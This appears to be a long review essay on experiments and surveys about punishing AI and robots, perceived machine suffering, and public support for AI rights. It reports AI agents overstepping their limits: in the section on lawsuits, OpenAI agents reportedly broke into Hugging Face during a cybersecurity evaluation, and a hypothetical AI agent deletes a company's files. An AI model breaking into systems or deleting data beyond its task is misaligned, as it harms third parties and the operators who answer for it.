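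Study 4 tested two possible reasons. Punishment may work as communication, by telling wrongdoers that what they did was wrong, which fails if the wrongdoer cannot understand the message. Or it may work as retribution, by making wrongdoers suffer in return, which fails if the wrongdoer cannot suffer. The difference matters for whether people could come to see a punished machine as a victim. If people miss retribution, they are looking for suffering in the machine and not finding it. If they miss communication, an AI that could explain what it had done wrong might satisfy them without seeming to feel anything. The paper's full title adds that machines are not capable "of Experiencing Punishment", which emphasizes the missing suffering.

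A final supplemental study explored whether dissatisfied punishers take out their aggression on innocent human bystanders. If they do, punishing a machine could create a human victim. The mock jurors who moved an AI's share of the fault to the injured person did something similar, though no one measured any anger in them.

People's satisfaction with a punishment is an imperfect measure of how much suffering they perceive. They may find it unsatisfying to punish a machine because its owner can buy another one, or because they think whoever is really responsible hasn't been punished. Someone might also see slightly more feeling in a punished machine and still think it suffered far less than a person would. Eng and Yam's results make a large rise in perceived suffering unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

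Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by an AI leaves the victims and the public feeling that nobody has put things right. Danaher's retribution gap concerns whether anyone deserves punishment, but the satisfaction gap could exist even if someone does, since a victim may want the AI itself punished and take little comfort from a fine on its developer.

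It is hard to say what would count as punishing an AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed adapting human penalties, with deletion in place of the death penalty and work for the public good in place of community service. Ungless and colleagues ask whether the public would regard deletion, reassignment or the loss of virtual assets as punishment. They note that an earlier study of accidents involving self-driving cars asked whether the engineer should be "punished" and whether the car should be "destroyed", as though the two were equivalent. They think destroying a car seems more like punishment than deleting one copy of a program, and they want experiments to test that intuition. They focus on AI without a body because people encounter it more often and human penalties are harder to apply to it.

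Their other questions are whether people expect different penalties for robots and for software, when blaming an AI takes blame away from its developers, and whether what people say about punishing machines matches what they do. On the last question, they describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra (2004) in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Similarly, the participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* wanted to punish machines without expecting the punishment to work as retribution or deterrence.

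Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, who think that if the state holds an AI accountable, people will come to see AI systems as more humanlike and capable than they are. This resembles the general-mind account, with an official verdict in place of ordinary blame. Abbott and Sarch give it as a reason against punishing AI, but it is still a prediction. Even if it is right, people might mainly see more free will and understanding in the AI, which would make it seem more blameworthy without making it seem able to suffer.

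### The case for revenge

*Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) makes a legal case for punishing robots that depends on the robots feeling nothing. It begins with a pedestrian hit by a car. Suppose a generous public fund pays the pedestrian's costs at once, and the driver faces no consequences, not even a higher insurance premium. The pedestrian is no worse off financially but may still feel a nagging frustration because the driver is no longer involved.

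On Mulligan's account, retribution concerns what a wrongdoer deserves, while revenge also involves the victim's own desire. Revenge aims to satisfy the victim by restoring the social standing and balance of power between victim and wrongdoer. Harming the wrongdoer is only one way to do this. A judge's verdict or a sincere apology can also satisfy the victim, and many duels restored both men's honour without hurting either of them. Mulligan cites a study in which revenge satisfied people when its target also recognised why it was happening, and other research in which revenge left people dwelling on the offence for longer.

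Suppose a gardening robot that learns starts breaking an apartment building's windows instead of pruning its bushes. Other robots of the same model behave normally, and even the programmers cannot explain what went wrong. Mulligan argues that the robot itself is best seen as the cause of the damage. A court can still make the manufacturer pay, but victims cannot simply decide to get their satisfaction from somebody else.

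Since a robot may be unable to acknowledge its wrongs in a way that humans appreciate, Mulligan thinks that an authority or the public should formally recognise the revenge. Possible penalties range from erasing some or all of the robot's memory to making the owner forfeit it. Medieval law offers two models. Under the English deodand, an owner whose property had killed someone could pay its value instead of losing it. Under "noxal surrender", the owner gave the animal or object to the victim or the victim's family. Mulligan suspects that noxal surrender would satisfy people best, and that a victim might be justified in taking the robot to an empty field and hitting it with a baseball bat.

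One objection to Mulligan's proposal is that beating robots could make people crueller. The robot ethicist Kate Darling has argued for laws against cruelty to social robots for this reason, much as Kant thought a man who mistreats his dog damages his own humanity. Mulligan accepts that torturing an innocent robot might make people crueller, but thinks sanctioned revenge on a guilty one could repair the victim's confidence. Both are claims about psychology, and Mulligan offers no experiment on revenge against robots. Eng and Yam's findings are discouraging for the proposal, though Mulligan could reply that official recognition matters more than the punishment.

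Mulligan counts it as an advantage that a punished robot "will experience neither pain nor shame". This advantage would shrink if the punishment made people think the robot felt them. In a footnote, Mulligan recounts a military test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. Each mine blew off a leg, and the robot kept crawling on the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane. Nobody was wronging or punishing the robot, so his reaction supports the idea that a visibly damaged machine can arouse pity by itself. A victim who beat a robot with a baseball bat might react the same way.

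### Shocks, hammers and minus points

A few researchers have had people punish real robots for their errors. In *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005), 20 students and staff at a Dutch university taught word combinations to a robot that could show emotions on its face and shake its arms. They had to give it an electric shock for every mistake, adding 15 volts each time. The experiment copied Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which participants believed they were shocking another person. As the voltage rose, the robot moved more violently, complained in a synthesised voice that the shocks were hurting it, and asked participants to stop. If participants hesitated, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

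All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's study that the researchers copied, 40 per cent did, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Participants pitied the robot, but they all gave in to the experimenter's urging. The researchers did not ask what participants thought the robot felt. Later researchers note that people doubted whether the shocks really affected the robot, which would explain why they could feel sorry for it and still shock it.

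*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a second experiment, in which 25 design students played with a small crawling robot that followed the light of a torch. After three minutes, a laptop always displayed a message that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and said that the robot had to die so that it could not pass on its genes. Most of the students whom the researchers could watch on video giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's participants had, while they hit the robot. Several objected, including one who said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," another who called the killing inhumane, and a third who said, "The robot is innocent."

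The last remark is the most telling, because it is about what the robot deserved. A student who thinks it unjust to hammer a robot for learning slowly has the reason to see a victim that dyadic completion requires. The researchers had also set some robots to follow the light well and others badly. The bad ones received about three times as many blows, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Bartneck and Hu suggest that students may have thought the clever robots were "sort of alive", but admit that those robots may only have looked more expensive. A camera fault prevented the researchers from measuring how long people hesitated.

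Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *Punishable AI*, tested increasingly severe punishments. They built a six-legged, insect-shaped robot, expecting people to find it more acceptable to punish than a more humanlike one. Their 20 participants believed they were training it to stay on a marked path, but it walked at random and learned nothing. Whenever it strayed, they had to scold it in the first two trials, shine a torch into its light sensor in the next two, and break off one of its legs in each of the last three. The robot trembled when they dazzled it or broke a leg. Participants preferred the more abstract punishments and felt uncomfortable with those that resembled punishing a human. Their discomfort may reflect pity, but it could also reflect embarrassment at scolding a robot.

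People are more willing to punish machines when the punishment is trivial. In *The carrot and the stick*, Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) had 12 people name and count objects in pictures with partners who made errors. The partners were supposedly a human, a computer and three robots. Participants could give a partner minus points for a wrong answer, and they did so to all of them. When the partners made few errors, participants punished the robot dog AIBO less often than the human or the computer, but the overall differences between partners were not significant, and hardly anyone believed they were playing with a robot. In a follow-up study, where AIBO was in the room for some participants, people praised it more than a human partner and punished it just as much.

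The robots in all these studies only made mistakes in a task, so participants had little to blame them for morally. The studies are therefore limited evidence about machines that have done something wicked. Participants were also following instructions, and a person who feels pressured into hurting a robot may see the experimenter as the wrongdoer and the robot as a fellow victim.

The robot's reaction seems to matter more than the punishment. Ungless and colleagues cite a study in which people hesitated to switch off a robot only if it objected that it was afraid of the dark. WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) describes a study in which Bartneck had people play a game in a team with a talking cat robot, which then begged not to be switched off. According to Rossmy and colleagues, people took about three times as long to switch off an agreeable and intelligent robot as a disagreeable and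 unintelligent one. Describing George as having emotions also raised his pain rating more than the stabbing did. If punishing an AI leads people to think that it suffers, the cause will probably be what it says or does in response. They may still mistreat it, since in another experiment on robot abuse, people who had learned to see a mind in a robot were no less likely to do so.

### Companies as villains but not as victims

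Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, found in four experiments that people think companies can have intentions but cannot feel pain. Participants were angry at a company when it was the villain but had little sympathy for it when it was the victim, and its perceived inability to feel helped to explain the lack of sympathy. People see most AI systems in a similar way, as having some agency but almost no capacity to feel. The public has been angry at companies for a century or more without seeming to pity them, which suggests that blame alone does not make an unfeeling thing look like a victim.

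The pattern had exceptions. Senior executives saw more feeling in companies and were as sympathetic to them as to individuals. Ordinary participants were also as sympathetic to Google as to individuals when the researchers presented it in a more human way. A sports team, which people saw as high in feeling and low in agency, drew more sympathy and less anger than companies did. Sympathy therefore rose with the feeling people saw in an organisation, which could depend on their familiarity with it or on how others presented it.

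Shoemaker (2019) describes a public that clearly thinks a company is to blame but cannot find anyone suitable to be angry with, so its anger simmers and soon fades. People who punish machines are left with a similar dissatisfaction. Neither kind of frustration seems to turn into pity, although nobody has followed angry people long enough to be sure.

### What a chief executive lends a company

In *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* (2018), Tang and Gray tested whether a visible leader gives people someone they can see as suffering when a company is punished. They begin by comparing fines on two companies. In 2014 Toyota paid a record $1.2 billion for selling cars with defective accelerators, and people still demanded tougher sanctions. The drug company Valeant paid about a tenth as much for overcharging patients, but its chief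 executive lost his job, and people seemed more satisfied. Many other things differed between the two cases, so the researchers ran six experiments.

In the first study, 302 people read about a metal manufacturer. Some saw a picture of its headquarters and others saw a picture of its chief executive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the company's capacity to feel at 3.58 if they saw the building and 4.11 if they saw the chief executive. A third group rated the chief executive's own capacity to feel at 5.52, so people who saw his picture had probably not confused him with the company. The picture made no difference to how much agency people thought the company had.

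In the punishment experiments, participants rated a technology company's mind, then read that it had used child labour and that angry members of the public had insulted it on social media and sent it threats. Participants then rated how much suffering the threats caused and how satisfied they were with the punishment.

| Experiment | Company's capacity to feel | Suffering from the threats | Satisfaction |
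|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people: headquarters, then chief executive | 4.25, 4.83 | 3.84, 4.85 | 2.79, 3.27 |
| 300 people: all staff receive the threats, then only the chief executive | 3.72, 4.36 | 4.07, 4.63 | 2.73, 3.13 |
| 301 people: chief executive with shallow emotions, then with deep emotions | 3.15, 5.91 | 4.13, 5.04 | 2.46, 2.94 |

A preregistered replication of the first of these experiments, with 668 people, found the same pattern. The differences in satisfaction were small, about a third of a standard deviation, and satisfaction never reached the middle of the scale. People found the punishment more satisfying when there was a visible chief executive, but most still thought justice had fallen short.

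Tang and Gray explain the results by arguing that the chief executive makes the company seem able to feel, so the threats seem to hurt it, and people are therefore more satisfied. The figures support the step from suffering to satisfaction better than the step from feeling to suffering. In the third experiment, describing the chief executive as deeply emotional raised the company's perceived capacity to feel by 2.76 points, nearly five times the rise in the first experiment, yet satisfaction rose by 0.48 points in both. Perceived suffering also rose by about the same amount in both. Tang and Gray's own mediation analysis of the first experiment attributes at most about 0.02 of the 0.48 points to the full sequence they propose. People seem to want somebody to have suffered, and a general capacity for feelings and desires matters much less to them.

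The questions about suffering asked how much pain and fear the threats caused, without saying to whom, so participants may have been rating the chief executive's suffering while thinking that the company felt nothing. Participants also rated the company's mind before they learned of its wrongdoing or punishment, so the experiments cannot show whether either changed how much feeling people saw in it.

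Two further experiments tested apologies from a restaurant that had given more than 30 customers food poisoning. In the first, people found the apology more sincere when it came from the chief executive's social media account (4.80) than from the restaurant's account with its logo (4.24) or from a server (4.33). The chief executive and the server had the same name and photograph, but the woman made the restaurant seem more able to feel only when she was presented as chief executive, so a human face helped only if it belonged to someone who stood for the whole organisation. The second experiment, with a more formal apology and 601 people, found similar but smaller differences between the chief executive and the logo. That result deserves a little caution, because Tang and Gray tripled their planned sample after the first data showed no reliable difference in perceived feeling.

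### An AI with a face, a name or a voice

An AI's persona resembles the chief executive in standing for the whole system. A chatbot with a name and a warm voice apologises as the system itself, whereas the server spoke on the restaurant's behalf. But the chief executive was a human being who could obviously be frightened, and the perceived suffering may have come from that. An AI's persona has no human being behind it. The company experiments suggest that a persona will make an AI seem more able to feel, but they overstate how much its punishment would seem to hurt.

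A persona could also change how much people want to punish the AI, but the evidence conflicts. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, found that people wanted to punish an algorithm less than a human for the same discrimination, but the more humanlike the algorithm, the more they wanted to punish it. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, found workers more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. In the game with minus points, however, people tended to punish the most humanlike and animal-like robots less. The type of offence may explain the difference. A humanlike manner makes a machine seem more capable of meaning what it does, which counts against it when it discriminates or criticises, but a robot dog that miscounts the objects in a picture is easy to forgive.

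To be seen as a victim, a punished AI must seem wronged as well as able to suffer. In Tang and Gray's experiments, people found threats more satisfying when the threats seemed to cause more suffering. Seeing a wrongdoer suffer pleased them, or at least displeased them less. An AI with a face might also look more like a sufferer after its punishment, and people who condemned it might be glad. The people most likely to object would be those who were fond of it or thought its makers were using it as a scapegoat, and they would object because they thought the punishment unjust. Deleting the AI could therefore satisfy one group and distress the other, and giving it a persona would strengthen both reactions.

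Tang and Gray worry that people who are satisfied by a chief executive's fall may lose interest in changing the rules that allowed the wrongdoing, and that a company can get through a scandal by sacrificing one leader after another. A company could do this more cheaply with an AI by publicly retiring a named character and keeping the system underneath it. Ungless and colleagues ask whether designers might deliberately use humanlike features to direct blame in this way. Researchers could test this by telling participants about a company that deletes an AI after it causes harm, and giving the AI a face and name in only one version of an otherwise identical story. They could then ask participants how much the AI suffered, whether it deserved to, and what they still want the company to do.

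## Does seeing feeling in a machine make people want to give it rights?

Seeing feeling in a machine makes people only slightly more inclined to give it rights. In experiments, people who are told that an AI can feel become slightly more concerned about how others treat AI. Most Americans agree that a machine with feelings would deserve respect, but only a third or slightly more would give it legal rights. Someone who sees a punished or apologetic machine as suffering may therefore want people to treat it more kindly without wanting it to have legal rights.

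The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly vary what people read about an AI. A correlation between seeing feeling in machines and wanting to give them rights might be explained by a general fondness for machines, but random assignment rules out that explanation.

### Which AIs people would least like to harm

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between products whose features vary at random. Each of their 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of imaginary "artificial beings" and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description listed seven of 11 possible features. The researchers estimated how much each feature raised the chance that participants would choose an AI, averaged over the other features.

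| Feature of the AI | Comparison | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all, to a great extent | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | Not at all, to a great extent | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | Not at all, to a great extent | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | Not at all, to a great extent | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | No body, human-like body | 15.9 |
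| Tries to avoid damage | Not at all, to a great extent | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | Not at all, to a great extent | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | Not at all, to a great extent | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | Not at all, to a great extent | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence | Somewhat, to a great extent | 8.4 |

The 11th feature was the AI's purpose. Participants were 8 to 12 points more likely to choose a social companion than an AI for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

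The descriptions covered only behaviour, because some people think an AI cannot have feelings. Participants read that an AI expressed emotions, for example, but not that it felt them. Trying to avoid damage is perhaps the behaviour most suggestive of pain, but it raised concern only about half as much as expressing emotions did.

Typecasting implies that people will worry less about harming an AI the more it seems like a moral agent. In this experiment, an AI's acting on moral judgments raised people's concern about harming it at least as much as any other feature did. Because the features varied at random, a general fondness for machines cannot explain this result.

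Ladak and colleagues point out that four of the five most influential features concern how well an AI treats people. They suggest that people see AI as a threat to their resources, identity and survival, and so give moral concern only to machines that seem to mean well. They did not test this explanation. People may also favour machines that resemble humans. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked AIs with features that made the AIs seem more human.

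People who blame a machine presumably think it has failed at moral judgment, cooperation or both. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files and then says it feels terrible. If the effects in the table simply add up, the AI gains 22 points for expressing emotion but loses 41 if people decide that it neither acts on moral judgments nor cooperates. They might therefore see more feeling in it and still be less reluctant to harm it. This calculation probably overstates people's concern for the AI, because none of the imaginary AIs had done anything wrong, and sabotage lowered concern for the office assistants in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues.

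Participants had to pick one AI from each pair, even if they thought it would be fine to harm both, so the experiment shows which machines people would protect first but not how much they would object to harming any of them. Ladak and colleagues also note that attributing rights is a separate part of moral consideration, which they did not measure.

### Telling people that an AI can feel

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments, with 2,702 US adults, that tested feeling more directly. Participants read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In one description, Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze blew through the room, and in another it felt nothing. An autonomous Corion switched itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations, while a non-autonomous one stayed off until somebody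 needed it. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second only sentience (the capacity to feel), and the last two both.

Participants rated Corion's mind, then how much they agreed with statements about robots and AIs in general, such as that they deserve respect (treatment) or that considerations of fairness apply to them (fairness). The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics, and asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

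| Experiment | Treatment: autonomy | Treatment: sentience | Fairness: autonomy | Fairness: sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (254 people) | 0.44 | – | 0.33 | – |
| Second (256 people) | – | 0.24* | – | 0.26 |
| Third (741 people) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.14* | 0.26 |
| Fourth (1,451 people) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The average effect on moral concern, weighted by experiment size, is about 0.28 for sentience and 0.22 for autonomy. Both effects are small, and so is the gap between them. The researchers conclude that sentience changes people's reactions more than autonomy does, with average effects of 0.90 and 0.70, but those averages cover seven outcomes, including how much mind participants saw in Corion, which the descriptions changed a great deal.

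The second experiment suggests that perceived feeling may bring little concern. The sentient description raised Corion's sentience rating from 6 to 69 out of 100, but raised the treatment score by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, or 6 per cent of the scale's length. The slope among AIs in the survey of 26 entities by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues would predict a gain of about 27 points out of 100 in moral standing from that 63-point rise. The two measures differ, since people who were moved by Corion may not have changed their minds about AIs in general. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the survey's slope as the effect of making people see more feeling in a machine.

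In the fourth experiment, moral concern was lowest among people who read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, and about equally high in the other three groups, so having both capacities added little to having one. People may therefore feel some concern for an autonomous AI even after reading that it feels nothing. Autonomy also made participants see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three.

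In the first two experiments, every participant also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. Because the blame never varied, these experiments cannot show whether it made people more sympathetic. But people who had read that Corion could not feel rated its sentience at only 6 out of 100 after learning of the blame, so the blame evidently did not lead them to see it as sentient.

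### Respect without rights

In surveys, support for protecting AI falls as the proposed protection gets closer to legal status. The research organisation Sentience Institute has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults since 2021. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. Moral concern for AI had risen since 2021.

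Support for a ban on developing sentient AI is higher and has also grown, from 58 per cent of respondents in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that it had reached 66 per cent by late 2024. In the same wave, 17 per cent thought that sentient AI already existed. Pauketat (2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 in *2025 End of Year Summary* but gives no results from it. People can support a ban because they worry that a machine might suffer or because they fear it, and the figures do not show which motive is more common.

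Pauketat and colleagues also ran the 2024 survey on Prolific, the website that recruited participants for the Corion and conjoint experiments. Its users expressed less moral concern for AI than the nationally representative sample, and only 57 per cent supported the ban. Their much greater experience with AI does not seem to explain the gap, because people with more exposure to AI tended to show more concern. The experiments may therefore understate how much the American public cares about machines, though this matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

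A May 2024 survey suggests that most people will need more convincing before they give an AI any moral consideration. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience would exist by various dates. It also asked how confident they would need to be that an AI had such experience before giving it at least some moral consideration.

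| Median answer | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an AI existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that one will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that one will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Confidence needed for some moral consideration | 67% | 65% |

The public's typical forecast for 2100 is still below its typical threshold. The comparison is rough, because a person's confidence about a particular AI could be much higher than the chance they give to any such AI existing. Some people also have a much lower threshold than others, and neither group required certainty.

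Even when respondents assumed that an AI had subjective experience, they favoured only some protections for it. More agreed than disagreed that it should have respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Civil and political rights, such as voting and citizenship, were among the least popular proposals. Computing rights, such as access to energy and updates, were also among the least popular, although 49 per cent of the public and 35 per cent of AI researchers supported them. Both groups were divided on whether to protect such an AI's welfare for its own sake. Some people may want to protect a machine because cruelty to it would be bad for humans.

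The two surveys give different results on bans. In the 2024 survey on subjective experience, only 31 per cent of the public supported a government ban on AI systems that have it, and 41 per cent opposed one. The AIMS figure for agreement leaves out people with no opinion, which raises it. "Sentient" may also sound more alarming than "subjective experience".

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 US adults about AI that could feel pleasure and pain, assuming it existed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law should protect the welfare of nine groups. They also said whether each group included at least some "persons" and whether it should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases (legal standing). The table shows five of the groups.

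| Group | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Companies | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI came last of the nine groups on both legal questions. Participants wanted slightly less protection for companies than for sentient AI, but were much more willing to let companies sue. Most were also willing to let the environment sue, although a river cannot feel pain. Legal status seems to depend much less than moral concern does on whether something can feel. People may favor legal status for things that already have it, or for things they think society needs to deal with in court.

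Participants in Martínez and Winter's survey thought the law should protect sentient AI about twice as much as it does now (50 against 24). Liberals wanted more protection than conservatives did and were more likely to accept that some sentient AIs are persons. Martínez and Winter did not ask about AI without feelings, so their survey cannot show how much the assumption of sentience increased support for protection.

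Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Thirty-eight per cent said some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, "such as protections and obligations", and 34 per cent said no AI should have legal rights. Only 8 per cent thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans. The poll had a margin of error of nearly seven points and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether emotional support from a chatbot makes people more likely to support AI rights. The most popular answer also covers both protections and obligations, so people who mainly wanted to make AI accountable could have chosen it.

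### Rivers and companies as precedents

Learning about the law can change people's opinions about AI rights, even if they learn nothing about whether machines can feel. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 US participants whether future AI programs or robots should have 11 rights. On average, participants opposed ten of them, most strongly the right to hold assets and the right to life. They supported only a right against cruel treatment and punishment, which Kate Darling had proposed.

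Participants then read a set of cards, which took them about a minute and a half, and answered the questions again. Depending on the group, the cards gave one of four messages:

- Non-humans such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River already have legal rights and duties.
- Legal personhood is not only for natural beings.
- Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires.
- Women, slaves and children have not always had the same rights as other people.

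The first message raised average support the most, by 0.41 points (0.44 standard deviations), and the last raised it the least, by 0.13 points. The first message most increased support for the rights to sue and be sued (0.60 points), to enter contracts (0.58) and to hold assets (0.55), all of which companies already have. The cards had no reliable effect on support for the right against cruelty, which people already supported.

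No group answered the questions twice without reading any cards, so some of the increase may come from repeating the questions, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the cards at random. The cards about non-humans raised support by about 0.28 points more than the cards about human history. That is a modest gain from a very short text, and Lima and colleagues measured it immediately, without checking whether it lasted.

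The gain was also too small to turn average opposition into support. Before reading the cards, participants rated the right to sue and be sued at −0.83 on average. If the readers of the cards about non-humans started from that average, they ended at about −0.23, still slightly opposed. Across all the groups, about one in six participants who had largely opposed AI rights moved to the positive side. In a repeat with a demographically representative sample, 164 people ranked the rights in a similar order.

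Lima and colleagues did not ask what participants thought the machines could feel, but learning that a river has legal rights is unlikely to make a robot seem more able to suffer. Support for AI rights can apparently grow because a legal precedent makes the idea seem less strange. Holding machines accountable might then lead people to support rights for them without seeing any feeling in them. Someone who learns that companies can be sued, and can also sue, may begin to think the two go together. The experiment does not test this directly. None of the cards described a law that held an AI liable, and "sue and be sued" combined the two, so participants could not accept an AI's power to sue and reject its liability to be sued, or the reverse.

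Participants also supported some rights more when the statement was indirect, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", than when it explicitly gave robots a right. A campaign might therefore win more support for a rule about what people may do to machines than for an equivalent right.

### From opinions to behaviour

The evidence so far covers only what people say they support, and saying that a robot deserves respect is easy. Two experiments on robot bullying tested whether seeing a mind in a robot also changes how people act.

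In the first study, 193 people read a story in which someone mistreated a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off after it asked to stay on. Some participants first read that the robot could think and feel, and others read that it could not, even if it seemed to. Those told it could think and feel condemned the mistreatment slightly more (3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale). The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions caused the difference, but both averages were below the middle of the scale.

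In the second experiment, 67 people each spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot that chirps and makes expressions with its eyes. Again, some had read that it could think and feel and others that it could not. They gave Vector commands that made it seem pleased, such as asking for a fist bump, and did things that made it seem upset, such as turning it upside down and shaking it. Participants then chose one of four reviews to display beside the robot at a public open day. All four were positive and about equally informative, but two were condescending towards Vector. Participants later rated how acceptable it would be for someone to keep mistreating the robot.

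People who had read that the robot Vector had a mind condemned its mistreatment more, by about half a standard deviation. But they were no less likely to choose a condescending review, which the researchers used to measure willingness to humiliate the robot. In an unplanned analysis, people who chose a condescending review objected more to mistreating Vector.

That last result suggests that the reviews were a poor measure of cruelty. Someone fond of a small robot may talk down to it affectionately, as people do with pets, and a condescending but positive review could express the same feeling. With only 67 people, the experiment would also probably have detected a difference in their choices only if it had been about a third of participants or more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attributing a mind to a robot protects it, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

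Other evidence also suggests that seeing a mind in a machine does not reliably prevent mistreatment. Researchers who interviewed children who had abused a humanlike robot in a shopping mall found that most saw it as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings. Bullying may even require some belief in a mind, because there is little point in humiliating something that cannot be humiliated. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt guilty about causing their chatbot's "death" when they deleted the app, which suggests they deleted it despite feeling that they owed it something.

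## Could legal duties for AI create political pressure for AI rights?

Legal duties for AI could one day help create political pressure for AI rights, but the idea is almost untested, and American legislators who have acted so far have mostly tried to rule out both. The prediction has five steps. A law makes an AI itself answerable for harm, the public hears about machines that courts have found at fault or punished, some people come to see those machines as suffering, a few of them organise, and legislators respond with protections. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). Those odds are invented, but they show how a long sequence can be unlikely even when no single step is.

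### Lawsuits name companies

Because AI systems are not legal persons in American law, people who sue over AI sue companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026).

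Until a court finds a machine at fault, nobody can measure how the public would react. The closest evidence comes from mock jurors who gave an AI part of the fault, and from the headlines about Grok's apology, which many readers rejected. Even a real verdict might not keep attention on the AI for long, since people in most experiments blame the humans more.

### How a ruling affects opinion

Research on same-sex marriage offers the closest evidence on whether a legal decision changes what people think. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. In a controlled experiment, presenting a favourable ruling as likely increased support in both personal attitudes (what people themselves think) and perceived norms (what people believe others think).

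The real ruling on gay marriage had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves and found that people perceived more public support for gay marriage after the ruling, but their own attitudes stayed the same. A separate data set that compared different people, instead of following the same ones, showed the same pattern. One of the researchers wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* that the jump in perceived support was twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. The jump appeared among both liberals and conservatives. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard explains that personal opinions are hard to shift because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones.

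The gap between the experiment and the survey is a reason for caution in research on AI. A story about an AI on trial might well change readers' answers a few minutes later, but that change could still be a poor guide to the effect of a real verdict.

Other research suggests that laws can change private attitudes. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after states legalised same-sex marriage as it had before. But in the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling. If bias fell in some places and rose in others, the national average could stay flat, which might partly reconcile this with Tankard and Paluck's result. The states were not randomly assigned to legalise, though, and attitudes in those that did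 so early may have been changing faster anyway.

*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* summarises work by the political scientists Flores and Barclay, who list four possible public responses to such a law. People may turn against the group that benefits (backlash), come to accept it (legitimacy) or divide further (polarisation), or the law may reflect opinions that had already changed (consensus). The review found that most research on same-sex marriage points to legitimacy.

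The comparison with AI is loose because the 2015 ruling gave people a right, whereas a liability law would put a duty on a machine. Someone who hears that a court has found an AI agent liable may conclude that other people think machines can be guilty, but that is very different from concluding that machines can suffer.

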